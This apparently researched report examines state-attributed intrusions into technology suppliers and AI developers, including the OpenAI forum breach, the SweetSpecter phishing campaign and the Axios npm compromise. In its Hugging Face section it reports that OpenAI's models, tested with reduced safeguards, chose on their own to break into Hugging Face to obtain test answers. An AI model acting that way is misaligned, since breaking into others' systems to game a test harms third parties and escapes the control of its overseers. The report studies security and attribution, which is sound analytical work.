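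Microsoft did not reveal how many customers or emails were involved, as Neowin's *Microsoft reveals even more emails to customers were accessed by Russia-based hackers* noted. A count of customers would combine those whose own systems were accessed with the many for whom the hackers had read some correspondence with Microsoft and perhaps nothing else. Among the customers named here, only the Department of Veterans Affairs has described a login to its own systems.

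### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the problem of getting hackers out

On 24 January 2024, five days after Microsoft's announcement, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and other equipment to businesses, also disclosed a break-in. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), HPE told investors that hackers believed to be Midnight Blizzard had been taking data since May 2023 from a small percentage of its mailboxes, belonging to staff in cybersecurity, sales and other parts of the business.

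HPE told CRN that the mail was in Microsoft's Office 365 cloud service, but that does not show that the hackers came in through Microsoft. HPE has not explained how they got in. They were reading HPE's mail about six months before the password spray on Microsoft's test tenant, so they cannot have used passwords from the mail they later stole from Microsoft. Some of the victims were cybersecurity staff, which might suggest that the group was again looking for information about itself, but HPE did not say what the hackers wanted.

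In June 2023, HPE learned that hackers had taken a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing documents. It called in outside experts and tried to remove the intruders. On 12 December, someone told the company that Midnight Blizzard had also been in its email. A spokesperson would not tell Cybersecurity Dive who. HPE now thinks the two thefts were probably related, and that both began in May. Apparently, either the first investigation missed the larger email breach or the hackers found a way back in.

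Microsoft may have faced the same difficulty. It reported removing the hackers from its mailboxes, but it has not announced removing them from the source code repositories and internal systems they entered later. In 2025 it warned investors that the hackers could still use what they took, but companies routinely warn investors about things that might happen, so this is not evidence that the hackers are still inside. Even if Microsoft changes every stolen password, the hackers can keep any source code they copied.

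## Which other technology suppliers have state hackers entered, and why those?

The Russian hackers who copied Microsoft's emails used passwords they found in them to try to get into its customers' systems. State hackers have also broken into an email provider, the maker of a free clean-up program, companies that run other firms' computers, and a maker of network equipment. Each could give them a way to reach other targets. Most of these companies also had data or technology worth stealing for its own sake, so the motive is not always clear.

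| Case | What the supplier could give the hackers | Who was blamed | Who blamed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2014 | Users' mailboxes, including those of staff at other internet companies | Russia's FSB | US indictment, 2017 |
| CCleaner, 2017 | Computers inside large technology and telephone companies | A Chinese group | Security companies, some more firmly than others |
| Cloud Hopper, from 2014 | The networks of the suppliers' clients | China's Ministry of State Security | US indictment, 2018 |
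| F5, disclosed in 2025 | Flaws in equipment that many large organisations use | An unnamed state; China, in press reports | F5; Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| BRICKSTORM, reported in 2025 | Code to search for flaws, and routes to customers | Suspected Chinese groups | Google |

### Yahoo

In March 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, a Russian intelligence and law enforcement agency, and two criminal hackers over a break-in at Yahoo. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, the officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, directed and paid the hackers. One hacker was Alexsey Belan, whom the United States had already charged twice over other break-ins. Police in Europe arrested Belan in 2013, but he escaped to Russia, where the officers put him to work instead of detaining him.

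Belan got into Yahoo's network through employees' accounts. An FBI agent, Malcolm Palmore, thought the hackers had probably used spear phishing on a "semi-privileged" employee rather than a top executive, BGR reported. In late 2014 they obtained three things that together opened mailboxes:

- at least part of Yahoo's user database, with names, phone numbers, recovery email addresses and the data needed to forge login cookies for more than 500 million accounts
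- access to the internal tool that Yahoo used to manage those accounts
- the source code that Yahoo used to create its cookies

The hackers could read a journalist's mail by finding the account with the internal tool, using the stolen data and code to forge a login cookie for it, and loading that cookie into their own browser. Yahoo would then open the mailbox without asking for a password. Inquirer Technology's *Yahoo breach* compares the method to a skeleton key. Storm-0558 used a similar method against Microsoft more than eight years later.

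The hackers got into at least 6,500 accounts this way. Some belonged to people a Russian security service might want to watch, such as Russian journalists and Russian and American officials. Others belonged to employees of other internet providers whose networks the hackers hoped to enter.

The officers also used Yahoo's database to find accounts at Google and other providers, because it contained users' recovery email addresses. When they wanted to get into one of these accounts, they paid the second hacker, Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada, to get the password. They gave him more than 80 accounts to break into, and prosecutors counted at least 18 victims at other providers.

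Belan used the same access to make money. He searched users' mail for credit card and gift card numbers, redirected some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions, and helped spammers steal the contacts from 30 million accounts. In the invented Tarnfield case, the hackers' lack of interest in card numbers suggested that they were spies. The same reasoning would have misled investigators at Yahoo, because Belan was stealing for himself while working for a spy agency.

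The hackers lost their access to Yahoo's network in September 2016, but went on using the stolen information until at least that December.

The indictment is unusually specific about who was responsible. It names the officers and their unit, Center 18, which was also the FBI's contact point in Moscow for cybercrime, according to *Acting Assistant Attorney General Mary B. McCord Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*. But it remains an accusation, and when prosecutors announced the charges, Canada had arrested only Baratov, whose job was to break into accounts at other companies. A trial of Baratov alone would have tested little of the evidence about Yahoo's own network.

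### CCleaner

In 2017 hackers added malware to CCleaner, a program that removes unwanted files from a computer, and about 2.27 million customers downloaded the infected version. The hackers then used it to install further malware on 40 computers.

The hackers got in through Piriform, the company that made CCleaner. At five in the morning on 11 March 2017, they used the remote-control software TeamViewer to log in to a developer's computer that someone had left running, and got the password right the first time. The security company Avast, which bought Piriform that July, guesses in *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation* (2018) that the developer had used the same password for another service, which had leaked it.

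The hackers infected a second computer the next night. In April they installed a spying program called ShadowPad on four machines, including a build server. The first infected version of CCleaner appeared on 2 August, two weeks after Avast bought Piriform, the company that made it. The hackers were therefore already in Piriform's network when Avast bought it, much as an engineer at Affirmed Networks already had an infected device when Microsoft bought that company.

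Like the SolarWinds update three years later, the infected version of CCleaner carried a valid signature. Customers could download it from 15 August to 12 September, according to Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft*. Each infected computer sent the hackers' server its network name and a list of its installed and running programs. The server compared the network name with a list of companies. If it found a match, it sent the computer a second piece of malware, which could download more.

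Cisco Talos, the research team of the network-equipment maker Cisco, obtained files from this server and found Cisco on the list. iTnews' *Avast-spread CCleaner malware targeted tech companies* reports that the list had 23 companies, including Intel, Microsoft, Samsung and Vodafone. A company on the list had not necessarily been hacked, since the hackers also needed someone there to have installed the infected program.

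The count of 40 is fairly reliable because investigators recovered all but about 40 hours of the server's records. The server had apparently run out of disk space on 10 September, and the hackers had to rebuild its database. At first investigators had only the few days of records since then, in which Cisco Talos found 20 computers that had received the second stage. They later found the hackers' backup of the older records. Avast reports in *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* that 1,646,536 computers had contacted the server and that 40 had received the second stage.

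Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telephone company, and NEC, a Japanese electronics maker, had the most affected computers, judging by the network names that Avast published. Neither was on the list when investigators obtained it. Avast thinks the hackers had removed both companies after reaching them.

Cisco Talos concluded from the list that the hackers wanted valuable intellectual property. Avast noticed that they had also been considering telephone companies, web hosts and domain registrars, which sell web addresses. Such companies could have led them to more victims. Both motives are plausible, but there is no public evidence of what, if anything, the hackers took. Avast cautioned that the second stage could reach a company's computer without the hackers getting further into its network. It also had no proof that they had sent ShadowPad to any of the 40 machines.

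Besides lowering the risk of discovery, choosing so few victims hides the purpose of the operation, according to FireEye's report *Double Dragon*. A list of millions of CCleaner users shows very little about whom the hackers are after, unlike the addresses on a batch of phishing emails.

The evidence about who did it is mixed. The server's clock was set to Chinese time, and some of the code matched malware from an earlier Chinese group. Avast pointed out that hackers could easily forge such clues, so it looked at when they had logged in to the server, which was 83 times, mostly on weekdays. If they started work at eight or nine, the login times fitted Russia, Central Asia or India better than China, where they would have been starting at about midday. But Avast added that several people might have been working from different places.

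Secureworks, another security company, attributes the attack to a group it calls BRONZE ATLAS, which it says the Chinese government sponsors. It believes probably no other group used ShadowPad until about 2019. FireEye suspected Chinese spies and found similarities with APT41, a group that overlaps with BRONZE ATLAS, but decided it did not have enough information to name APT41. It found no shared code between the malware in CCleaner and the ShadowPad samples it had from similar attacks. The copy of ShadowPad inside Piriform is better evidence, because the hackers compiled it only eight days before installing it there. A Chinese group seems the most likely culprit, though the case is weaker than the one against the FSB officers.

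### Cloud Hopper

Many companies pay a managed service provider to run their computers remotely. The provider's technicians need powerful accounts on each client's network to install updates and fix faults. A hacker who takes over one of these accounts can enter the client's network without attacking it directly, and the client may see only what looks like routine maintenance. Breaking into one provider can give a hacker access to many clients, who have little control over the provider's security.

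Operation Cloud Hopper exploited this arrangement. It began in 2014, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hackers stole intellectual property from the providers and their clients, and used the providers' networks for further attacks. Security firms' names for the group include APT10, menuPass and Stone Panda.

In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The U.S. Department of Justice said they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. CRN's *U.S. Justice Department Indicts Chinese Hackers For Targeting MSPs* lists banking, telecommunications, consumer electronics and medical equipment among the affected companies' industries. The group also attacked NASA and companies exploring for oil and gas, according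 to Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018).

The Justice Department counts at least 45 technology companies in at least a dozen US states as victims. That figure covers intrusions going back to 2006, eight years before Cloud Hopper began, and the department lists those companies separately from the managed service providers. The figure is therefore not a count of clients whom the hackers reached through a provider.

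As in the Yahoo case, the indictment names people and an intelligence service, but no court had tested its allegations. Rod Rosenstein, then the deputy attorney general, said only that he hoped the defendants would one day face justice.

The spread of industries suggests that the hackers chose the providers mainly for their clients. A medical equipment maker and a bank, for example, have little in common except perhaps the company that runs their computers. The providers' own business secrets may also have been useful, but they would not explain why the hackers went on to enter so many other networks.

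### F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that large organisations put in front of their websites and internal systems to spread traffic across servers, control who can log in and block some attacks. According to Computer Weekly, 85 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use F5's technology. A flaw in that technology could let a hacker into many of these companies at the point where their users' traffic enters.

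On 15 October 2025 F5 announced that hackers working for a state had broken in and kept their access for a long time. It had known since 9 August but had delayed the announcement at the request of the US Department of Justice, The Hacker News (2025) reported. F5's announcement did not explain how the hackers had got in. They had reached the systems where its engineers develop BIG-IP and keep their technical notes, and had taken:

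- parts of the source code for BIG-IP
- information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed and was working to fix
- details of how some customers had set up their equipment

A hypothetical flaw shows why the first two are useful. The login page of a network device might leave room for a username of 64 characters but never check the length. A longer name could then overwrite other parts of the device's memory, which might let an attacker run programs on it. Outsiders normally have only the finished program, in machine instructions. To find the flaw, they must work out what those instructions do, or send the page thousands of strange inputs and see whether it crashes. With the source code, they can search for every place where the program copies text without checking its length.

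An internal flaw report can save hackers the work of finding a flaw, because it describes where the fault is and may explain how to trigger it. Until the maker releases a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. After that, hackers can still use it against customers who have not installed the update. The reports lose their value as customers update, but the code can help a thief find new flaws for as long as it stays in use.

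According to TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack*, F5 released updates with its announcement and said it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws, and of no one exploiting the undisclosed flaws it did know about. That is reassuring about the stolen reports, but F5 could not rule out flaws it had not found. BeyondMachines reported that CISA warned of an "imminent threat" to federal networks and set a deadline of 22 October for installing updates.

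Unlike the SVR's hackers at SolarWinds, the hackers who entered F5 do not seem to have tampered with the company's software. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, independent reviews found no evidence that they had altered F5's code or the systems that build and release it. Investigators also found no sign that they had reached F5's customer database, financial records or support cases.

Nobody has published how many organisations the hackers used what they stole to enter. In its *Threat Brief*, Unit 42 reported more than 600,000 machines behind internet-exposed BIG-IP equipment. That figure is a rough guide to how many systems a new flaw might endanger, but it doesn't measure how many the hackers had attacked.

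F5 said a state was responsible for the breach but did not say which one. Bloomberg's sources blamed China, specifically a group called UNC5221, which they said had been inside F5's network for at least 12 months. TechRepublic noted that Reuters could not immediately confirm the Chinese link. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the breach "has been attributed" to a China-based group, but this may only repeat the press reports. F5 had the logs, so its statement that a state was responsible deserves more weight than the anonymous claims about which state.

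### BRICKSTORM

Three weeks before F5's announcement, Google described a campaign by UNC5221 and related groups against similar targets in *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), which draws on investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant. Since March 2025, Mandiant had been finding a back door called BRICKSTORM at American law firms, outsourcing companies, technology companies and providers of online software. The hackers had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. *Another BRICKSTORM* refers to multiple investigations but doesn't give the total number of victims.

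In many cases the victims' logs did not go back far enough to show how the hackers got in. The remaining evidence suggests they entered through equipment at the edge of the network, such as the devices that let staff connect from home. In at least one case they exploited a zero-day vulnerability.

They also put the back door on this kind of equipment because it usually cannot run the security software that protects ordinary computers. Companies often forget to list these devices or collect their logs. From there, the hackers moved to vCenter, a program that manages virtual machines (complete computers simulated in software). An administrator can use vCenter to copy a virtual machine much as they would copy a file.

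In at least two cases the hackers copied machines that held their victims' login records or stored passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software on them never ran. According to a log that Google published, they began copying one company's login server at 3.37, had the copy within five minutes and deleted it within half an hour. They could search the copied files for passwords without touching the original server again.

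The hackers installed another copy of the BRICKSTORM malware, set to stay silent for months, after one victim had begun investigating. Mandiant concluded that the hackers were watching the investigation. The new copy would have given them a way back in if the company had removed only the malware it could see in use.

The hackers mostly wanted email and source code. They read mail through applications with broad access to mailboxes, some of which had the same "full_access_as_app" permission that Midnight Blizzard used at Microsoft. In some intrusions they chose the mailboxes of developers and system administrators, and in others those of people involved in matters of interest to the Chinese government. In several cases they logged in to internal code repositories with valid passwords and downloaded the contents.

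Google thinks the hackers might use the stolen data to develop zero-days and might reach customers through their technology suppliers, though it doesn't report seeing either happen. This theory explains why the hackers downloaded code and were interested in developers' mail, which may discuss unfixed flaws. It explains less well why they targeted law firms. They may have wanted the clients' documents, in which case the firms were still a way to get other organisations' secrets.

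Google says only that it suspects the groups are linked to China. The hackers worked mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Those hours fit the suspected link, but as with CCleaner, working hours are weak evidence on their own. Google also warns against equating UNC5221 with the Chinese group Silk Typhoon, as some reports do.

If Bloomberg's sources are right that UNC5221 breached F5, the breach is the clearest example of what Google feared, since the hackers took both code and reports of unfixed flaws. They reportedly spent 12 months inside F5, close to the average stay in BRICKSTORM intrusions. That similarity may point to UNC5221, but many spies try to stay hidden for as long as they can.

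### Cases from 2026

*Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that hackers had entered an Indian IT services company through an engineer's MacBook. Jade Sleet is Microsoft's name for a North Korean group. The engineer worked in DevOps, automating how the company builds and runs its software, so the laptop may have held logins for many other systems. Hackers can also use an IT services company to reach its clients, as in the Cloud Hopper campaign. Investigators found two back doors on the MacBook, FLATROOF and ROOFDECK, but that is not evidence that the hackers reached any clients.

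In November hackers linked to APT29, the SVR's group, used a script from the web analytics service Plerdy to attack iPhones and Android phones, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026). Website owners add such scripts to their pages to see how visitors behave, and each visitor's browser runs them automatically. The hackers could therefore use the hijacked script to attack visitors and steal data from their browsers and devices. They also used compromised websites, so they may not have broken into Plerdy itself.

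The same month, the German business software company SAP confirmed suspicious activity in its account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Kovacs (2026) wrote in *SAP Confirms Cyberattack, Source Code Reportedly Compromised* that hackers had reportedly used employees' stolen tokens to copy SAP's source code and change some of it. Jones (2026) described the attackers as unknown in *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code*, so this does not yet count as a state-attributed intrusion. SAP would be an obvious target for a state because so many large companies run its software, but criminals also steal tokens and source code.

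## Who broke into OpenAI in 2023, and how sure can anyone be?

As with the SAP attack, nobody has publicly identified who was behind the best-known break-in at an AI developer. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and copied information about how its AI was designed. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual. No source attributes this breach to a state, unlike some later attempts on the company. It often comes up in discussions of foreign spying because some employees thought a state could do the same.

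### What the hacker read

The public learned of the breach on 4 July 2024 from a New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The report relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. They said the hacker had copied details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but had not got into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

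If that is right, the hacker probably did not get any model weights. A staff forum can still contain algorithmic secrets, and even learning that an expensive experiment had failed could save a rival from paying to run it.

OpenAI has not published how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or which discussions the hacker copied, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the loss was. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement when it published the story, but the breach itself is not in doubt because OpenAI confirmed it. A spokesperson told TechRepublic that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*).

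### Why OpenAI kept quiet

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a staff meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The two anonymous sources said the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. The sources said the executives also did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

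The second reason depends on knowing who the hacker was, and it is weak even if the executives were right about that. A private hacker can sell stolen secrets to a government or publish them for anyone to read. Some private hackers also work for governments. Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada, broke into email accounts for the Russian officers charged over the Yahoo breach.

The executives could have argued instead that the technology was not yet dangerous enough for its theft to matter much to national security. In June 2024, Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, took roughly this view of her company's latest AI. Asked whether it could be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, she told The New York Times "No, probably not", but added that it might help a bad actor later.

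### How could OpenAI know who it was?

The claim that the hacker was a private individual comes from the two anonymous sources, who were reporting what OpenAI's executives believed and gave no level of confidence. OpenAI has published no evidence for it, and its spokespeople did not describe the hacker in their statements to The New York Times and TechRepublic.

The company may have had good grounds for its belief. The hacker might have boasted about the break-in, for instance, or used an account that led to a real person. But even with a name, a company can check only for obvious government links. If OpenAI did not have a name, it may have been judging by how the break-in looked, which is unreliable because states also use simple methods. Midnight Blizzard, for example, got into Microsoft later that year by guessing the password of an old test account.

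OpenAI did not report the break-in to the FBI, which could have compared it with other cases and asked the intelligence agencies what they knew. Reporting it was probably the company's best chance to test its conclusion.

That conclusion is still plausible, because a hacker can break into an AI developer without a government's help. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems in less than three days by combining two weaknesses. They had help from an AI model much more capable than any available in early 2023, so a similar break-in may have been harder then.

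The choice of target does little to identify the culprit. A spy would want to read OpenAI's technical discussions, but so would a competitor, a thief looking for something to sell or someone who was curious. OpenAI had the logs and believed the intruder was a private individual. Nobody has published evidence against that view, so it is the best available guess. The public information is so fragmentary, though, that an outsider could hold it only with what US intelligence agencies call low confidence.

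### What the employees feared

The headline's fears "that China could, too" concern a possible future breach. If one person could read the forum, a spy agency with far more money and staff could presumably do at least as much. That is a reasonable worry about OpenAI's security, but it is not evidence of who was behind the 2023 breach.

Even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some staff told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some of them came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

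One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Google's engineers had similarly broad access to code in 2009, which made it easier for the Aurora hackers to steal it. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material for them.

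OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive work and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the shared repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. The reply mostly addresses what a thief would find in the shared repository, and does not deny that many employees could read it.

AsiaOne published these complaints after US prosecutors charged OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Alfozan, a Saudi national, had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge concerns an insider rather than a network break-in, and a royal's business interest does not prove that the Saudi government was involved.

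### The memo and the dismissal

The best-known of the employees who raised concerns is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He says the memo was a major reason, and OpenAI denies this.

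Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that colleagues and some of OpenAI's leaders had mostly found the memo helpful, but that the leadership was very unhappy when he also sent it to a couple of board members. He said that the human resources department gave him an official warning, and that someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

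When OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, it mainly accused him of leaking. He said the accusation concerned a document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said that employees often did this at the time, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can, by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him that the leak would have led only to a warning if he had not already been warned over the memo.

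OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that Leopold Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about his account for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) gives a different version of the leak, citing a report by The Information that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly passing information to journalists.

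The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since OpenAI could regard the leak as the reason for the dismissal even if the earlier warning made the punishment harsher. A written record of the dismissal might settle the matter, but neither side has published one. Aschenbrenner was releasing essays about AI and starting an investment firm at the time of the interview, so he stood to gain from the attention. But he said he had turned down equity worth nearly a million dollars because accepting it meant signing an agreement that restricted what he could say. He also admitted that he had not always been diplomatic.

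US and California law also limited how OpenAI could respond to fears of Chinese spying, since it can't exclude employees because of their nationality. Matt Knight, then its head of security, said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this brought some risks it would have to work out.

### Was it the same incident?

The accounts also disagree about the order of events:

| Account | Order of events |
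|---|---|
| The New York Times | The hacker breaks in; Aschenbrenner then sends his memo to the board |
| OpenAI | The company deals with the breach and tells the board; Aschenbrenner joins afterwards |
| Aschenbrenner | He writes the memo at OpenAI; a "major security incident" follows a few weeks later; he then sends the memo to board members |

If Aschenbrenner joined only after OpenAI had dealt with the breach, it cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo there. He may have misremembered the order, or counted from when he heard about the breach. Or he may have been describing a second incident that OpenAI has not made public.

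Both The New York Times and OpenAI's spokesperson took Aschenbrenner's remarks to be about the forum breach. The transcript of Patel's interview once linked to another item at that point in the conversation. A footnote now explains that Aschenbrenner was not referring to that item, but it does not identify the incident he meant.

### The intruder at Hugging Face

In a more recent case, investigators did identify who was responsible. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to an autonomous system of AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. They took tens of thousands of actions over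 a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which AI model had powered the agents. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It did not accuse any government.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, and had reduced some of their safeguards for the test. The models worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them. Neither of Hugging Face's two suggestions was quite right.

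In this case, investigators had no human intruder to identify. OpenAI was responsible for the models and the test, but it said the models had chosen the target themselves.

OpenAI's 2026 admission that its agents hacked Hugging Face is credible because it was embarrassing and because both companies had evidence. OpenAI could examine what its models had done, and Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of what had happened. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the 2023 breach. It had less choice about disclosing the 2026 incident because Hugging Face had already made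 it public.

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue said after OpenAI's admission that his company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. That sophistication was a useful clue to what kind of organisation had the technology, but it did not show that a government was involved, or even that anyone had meant to attack Hugging Face.

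The cyberwarfare specialist Gary Elliott blamed Operation Aurora on a large military or intelligence agency because of its scale. He assumed that a complex operation needs many skilled people, whom few organisations besides governments can afford. That was a fair assumption in 2010, but it is much weaker for a new intrusion, because OpenAI's models found and used zero-days without a team of human hackers.

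## Which attacks that touched AI developers have been attributed to governments?

Nobody has publicly blamed a government for the break-ins at OpenAI in 2023 and Hugging Face in 2026. Companies have linked hackers from China, North Korea and Russia to several other incidents that involved AI developers or AI technology. In some of these, the developer was one of many victims, or the hackers used its product or name to target others.

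| Case | How AI came into it | What the hackers achieved | Suspected culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | They sent malware to OpenAI's staff | Nothing, according to OpenAI | A group thought to be based in China |
| Axios, 2026 | OpenAI used a programming library that they had poisoned | Their code ran in one OpenAI process | A North Korean group |
| Claude misuse, 2025 | They used Anthropic's model to hack others | A few break-ins at unnamed organisations | A Chinese state-sponsored group |
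| Drone software, reported in 2026 | They wanted AI software for drones | Theft of a complete software kit | Hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard |
| Impersonation, 2026 | They posed as an Anthropic employee | No reported theft | A group aligned with China |

### Fake support requests to OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), someone sent a few OpenAI employees emails in May 2024 that seemed to come from a ChatGPT user asking for help with a technical problem. The attached file, "some problems.zip", contained a Windows shortcut. Anyone who clicked on it would have seen a Word document listing ChatGPT error messages.

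In the background, the shortcut would have started SugarGh0st RAT, a "remote access trojan", which is malware that lets someone control a computer from elsewhere. The hackers could have used it to run commands, take screenshots, copy files and record what the employee typed, probably including passwords.

OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails before they reached the employees' work accounts. The hackers also emailed some employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally protect. OpenAI says the whole attempt failed but explains only how it stopped the emails to work addresses.

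OpenAI learned of the attack from an unnamed "credible source" whose security team had seen the emails. The source was probably the email security company Proofpoint, which OpenAI credits for the picture of the email. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, published in May 2024, describes an attachment with the same name, which the company first saw on 8 May. Proofpoint also thanks Yahoo's security team, so the tip could have come from Yahoo.

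Proofpoint found that the hackers had approached fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The matching attachment makes OpenAI the most likely candidate. Some of the recipients may have worked elsewhere, because Proofpoint also mentions targets in universities and government.

The sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI. The choice of recipients is better evidence for this than the wording of the email, because a fake complaint about ChatGPT would mention ChatGPT whatever the hackers wanted.

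Proofpoint also noted that Reuters reported on 8 May that the US government was working to restrict Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint first saw the attachment that same day, so the story is unlikely to have prompted the campaign, though the hackers could have been responding to earlier signs of the policy.

### Was SweetSpecter working for China?

The evidence that the hackers were Chinese is fairly limited. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers often use, and Cisco Talos and Proofpoint found traces of the Chinese language in the group's operations. Proofpoint had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. OpenAI relied on its source's assessment and called the group a "suspected China-based adversary", but did not say who the group worked for.

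The group's other targets look more like a spy agency's than a criminal's. They included a South Asian government organisation, an international media organisation and an American telecommunications company. State backing is plausible, but neither company established it. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*).

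OpenAI examined the servers behind the campaign and found that the hackers were also using ChatGPT. They had asked it about known software flaws and for help with debugging code and choosing attachment names that email filters would not block. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that its 2024 models had given the hackers nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

### Malicious code in Axios

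OpenAI's next known encounter with suspected state hackers came through Axios, a free library (ready-made code that programmers include in their own software) that helps programs send requests over the web. It has no connection to the news site Axios. Programmers download it more than 100 million times a week from npm, a public collection of such packages.

On 31 March 2026, hackers took over an Axios maintainer's npm account and published two new versions of the package. When npm installs a package, it also installs any other packages listed as required. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, by Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) for Google, reports that the hackers added their own package, "plain-crypto-js", to Axios's list.

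Their package came with a setup script that npm ran automatically, even if nobody opened a file or used Axios. The script checked whether the computer ran Windows, macOS or Linux, then downloaded a matching version of a back door that Google calls WAVESHAPER.V2. The script also tried to delete itself and replace the altered installation file with a clean one. The back door contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions and could list files or run more programs.

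The malicious versions were available for about three hours. During that time, OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of them, according to the company's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process used GitHub Actions, a service that runs programming tasks automatically.

The process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It also had access to the material needed for notarisation, an Apple check that an app normally has to pass before a Mac will open it without a warning. Someone who stole both might have been able to pass off malware as an OpenAI app. OpenAI does not list model weights or training code among the things the process could access.

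### Two settings that would have helped

OpenAI blamed a mistake in how it had set up the process. The setup identified a program by a "floating tag", a label that can be moved from one version to another. If it had used a fingerprint of one exact version instead, the process would not have accepted changed code under the same label.

OpenAI had also not set a minimum age for new packages, which would let it block any package published within, say, the past day. Even a one-day delay would have kept out the malicious versions of Axios, which were removed within hours. However, the setting also delays security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

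### Did the hackers steal the certificate?

OpenAI concluded that they probably did not. It based this partly on when the malicious code ran and when the process loaded the certificate, but it did not publish those times. It also found no evidence that the hackers had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

The company hired an outside firm to help investigate. It also checked every notarisation made with the old certificate and recognised all of them. This makes it unlikely that anyone had already used the certificate to get malware past Apple, but a thief could have kept it to use later.

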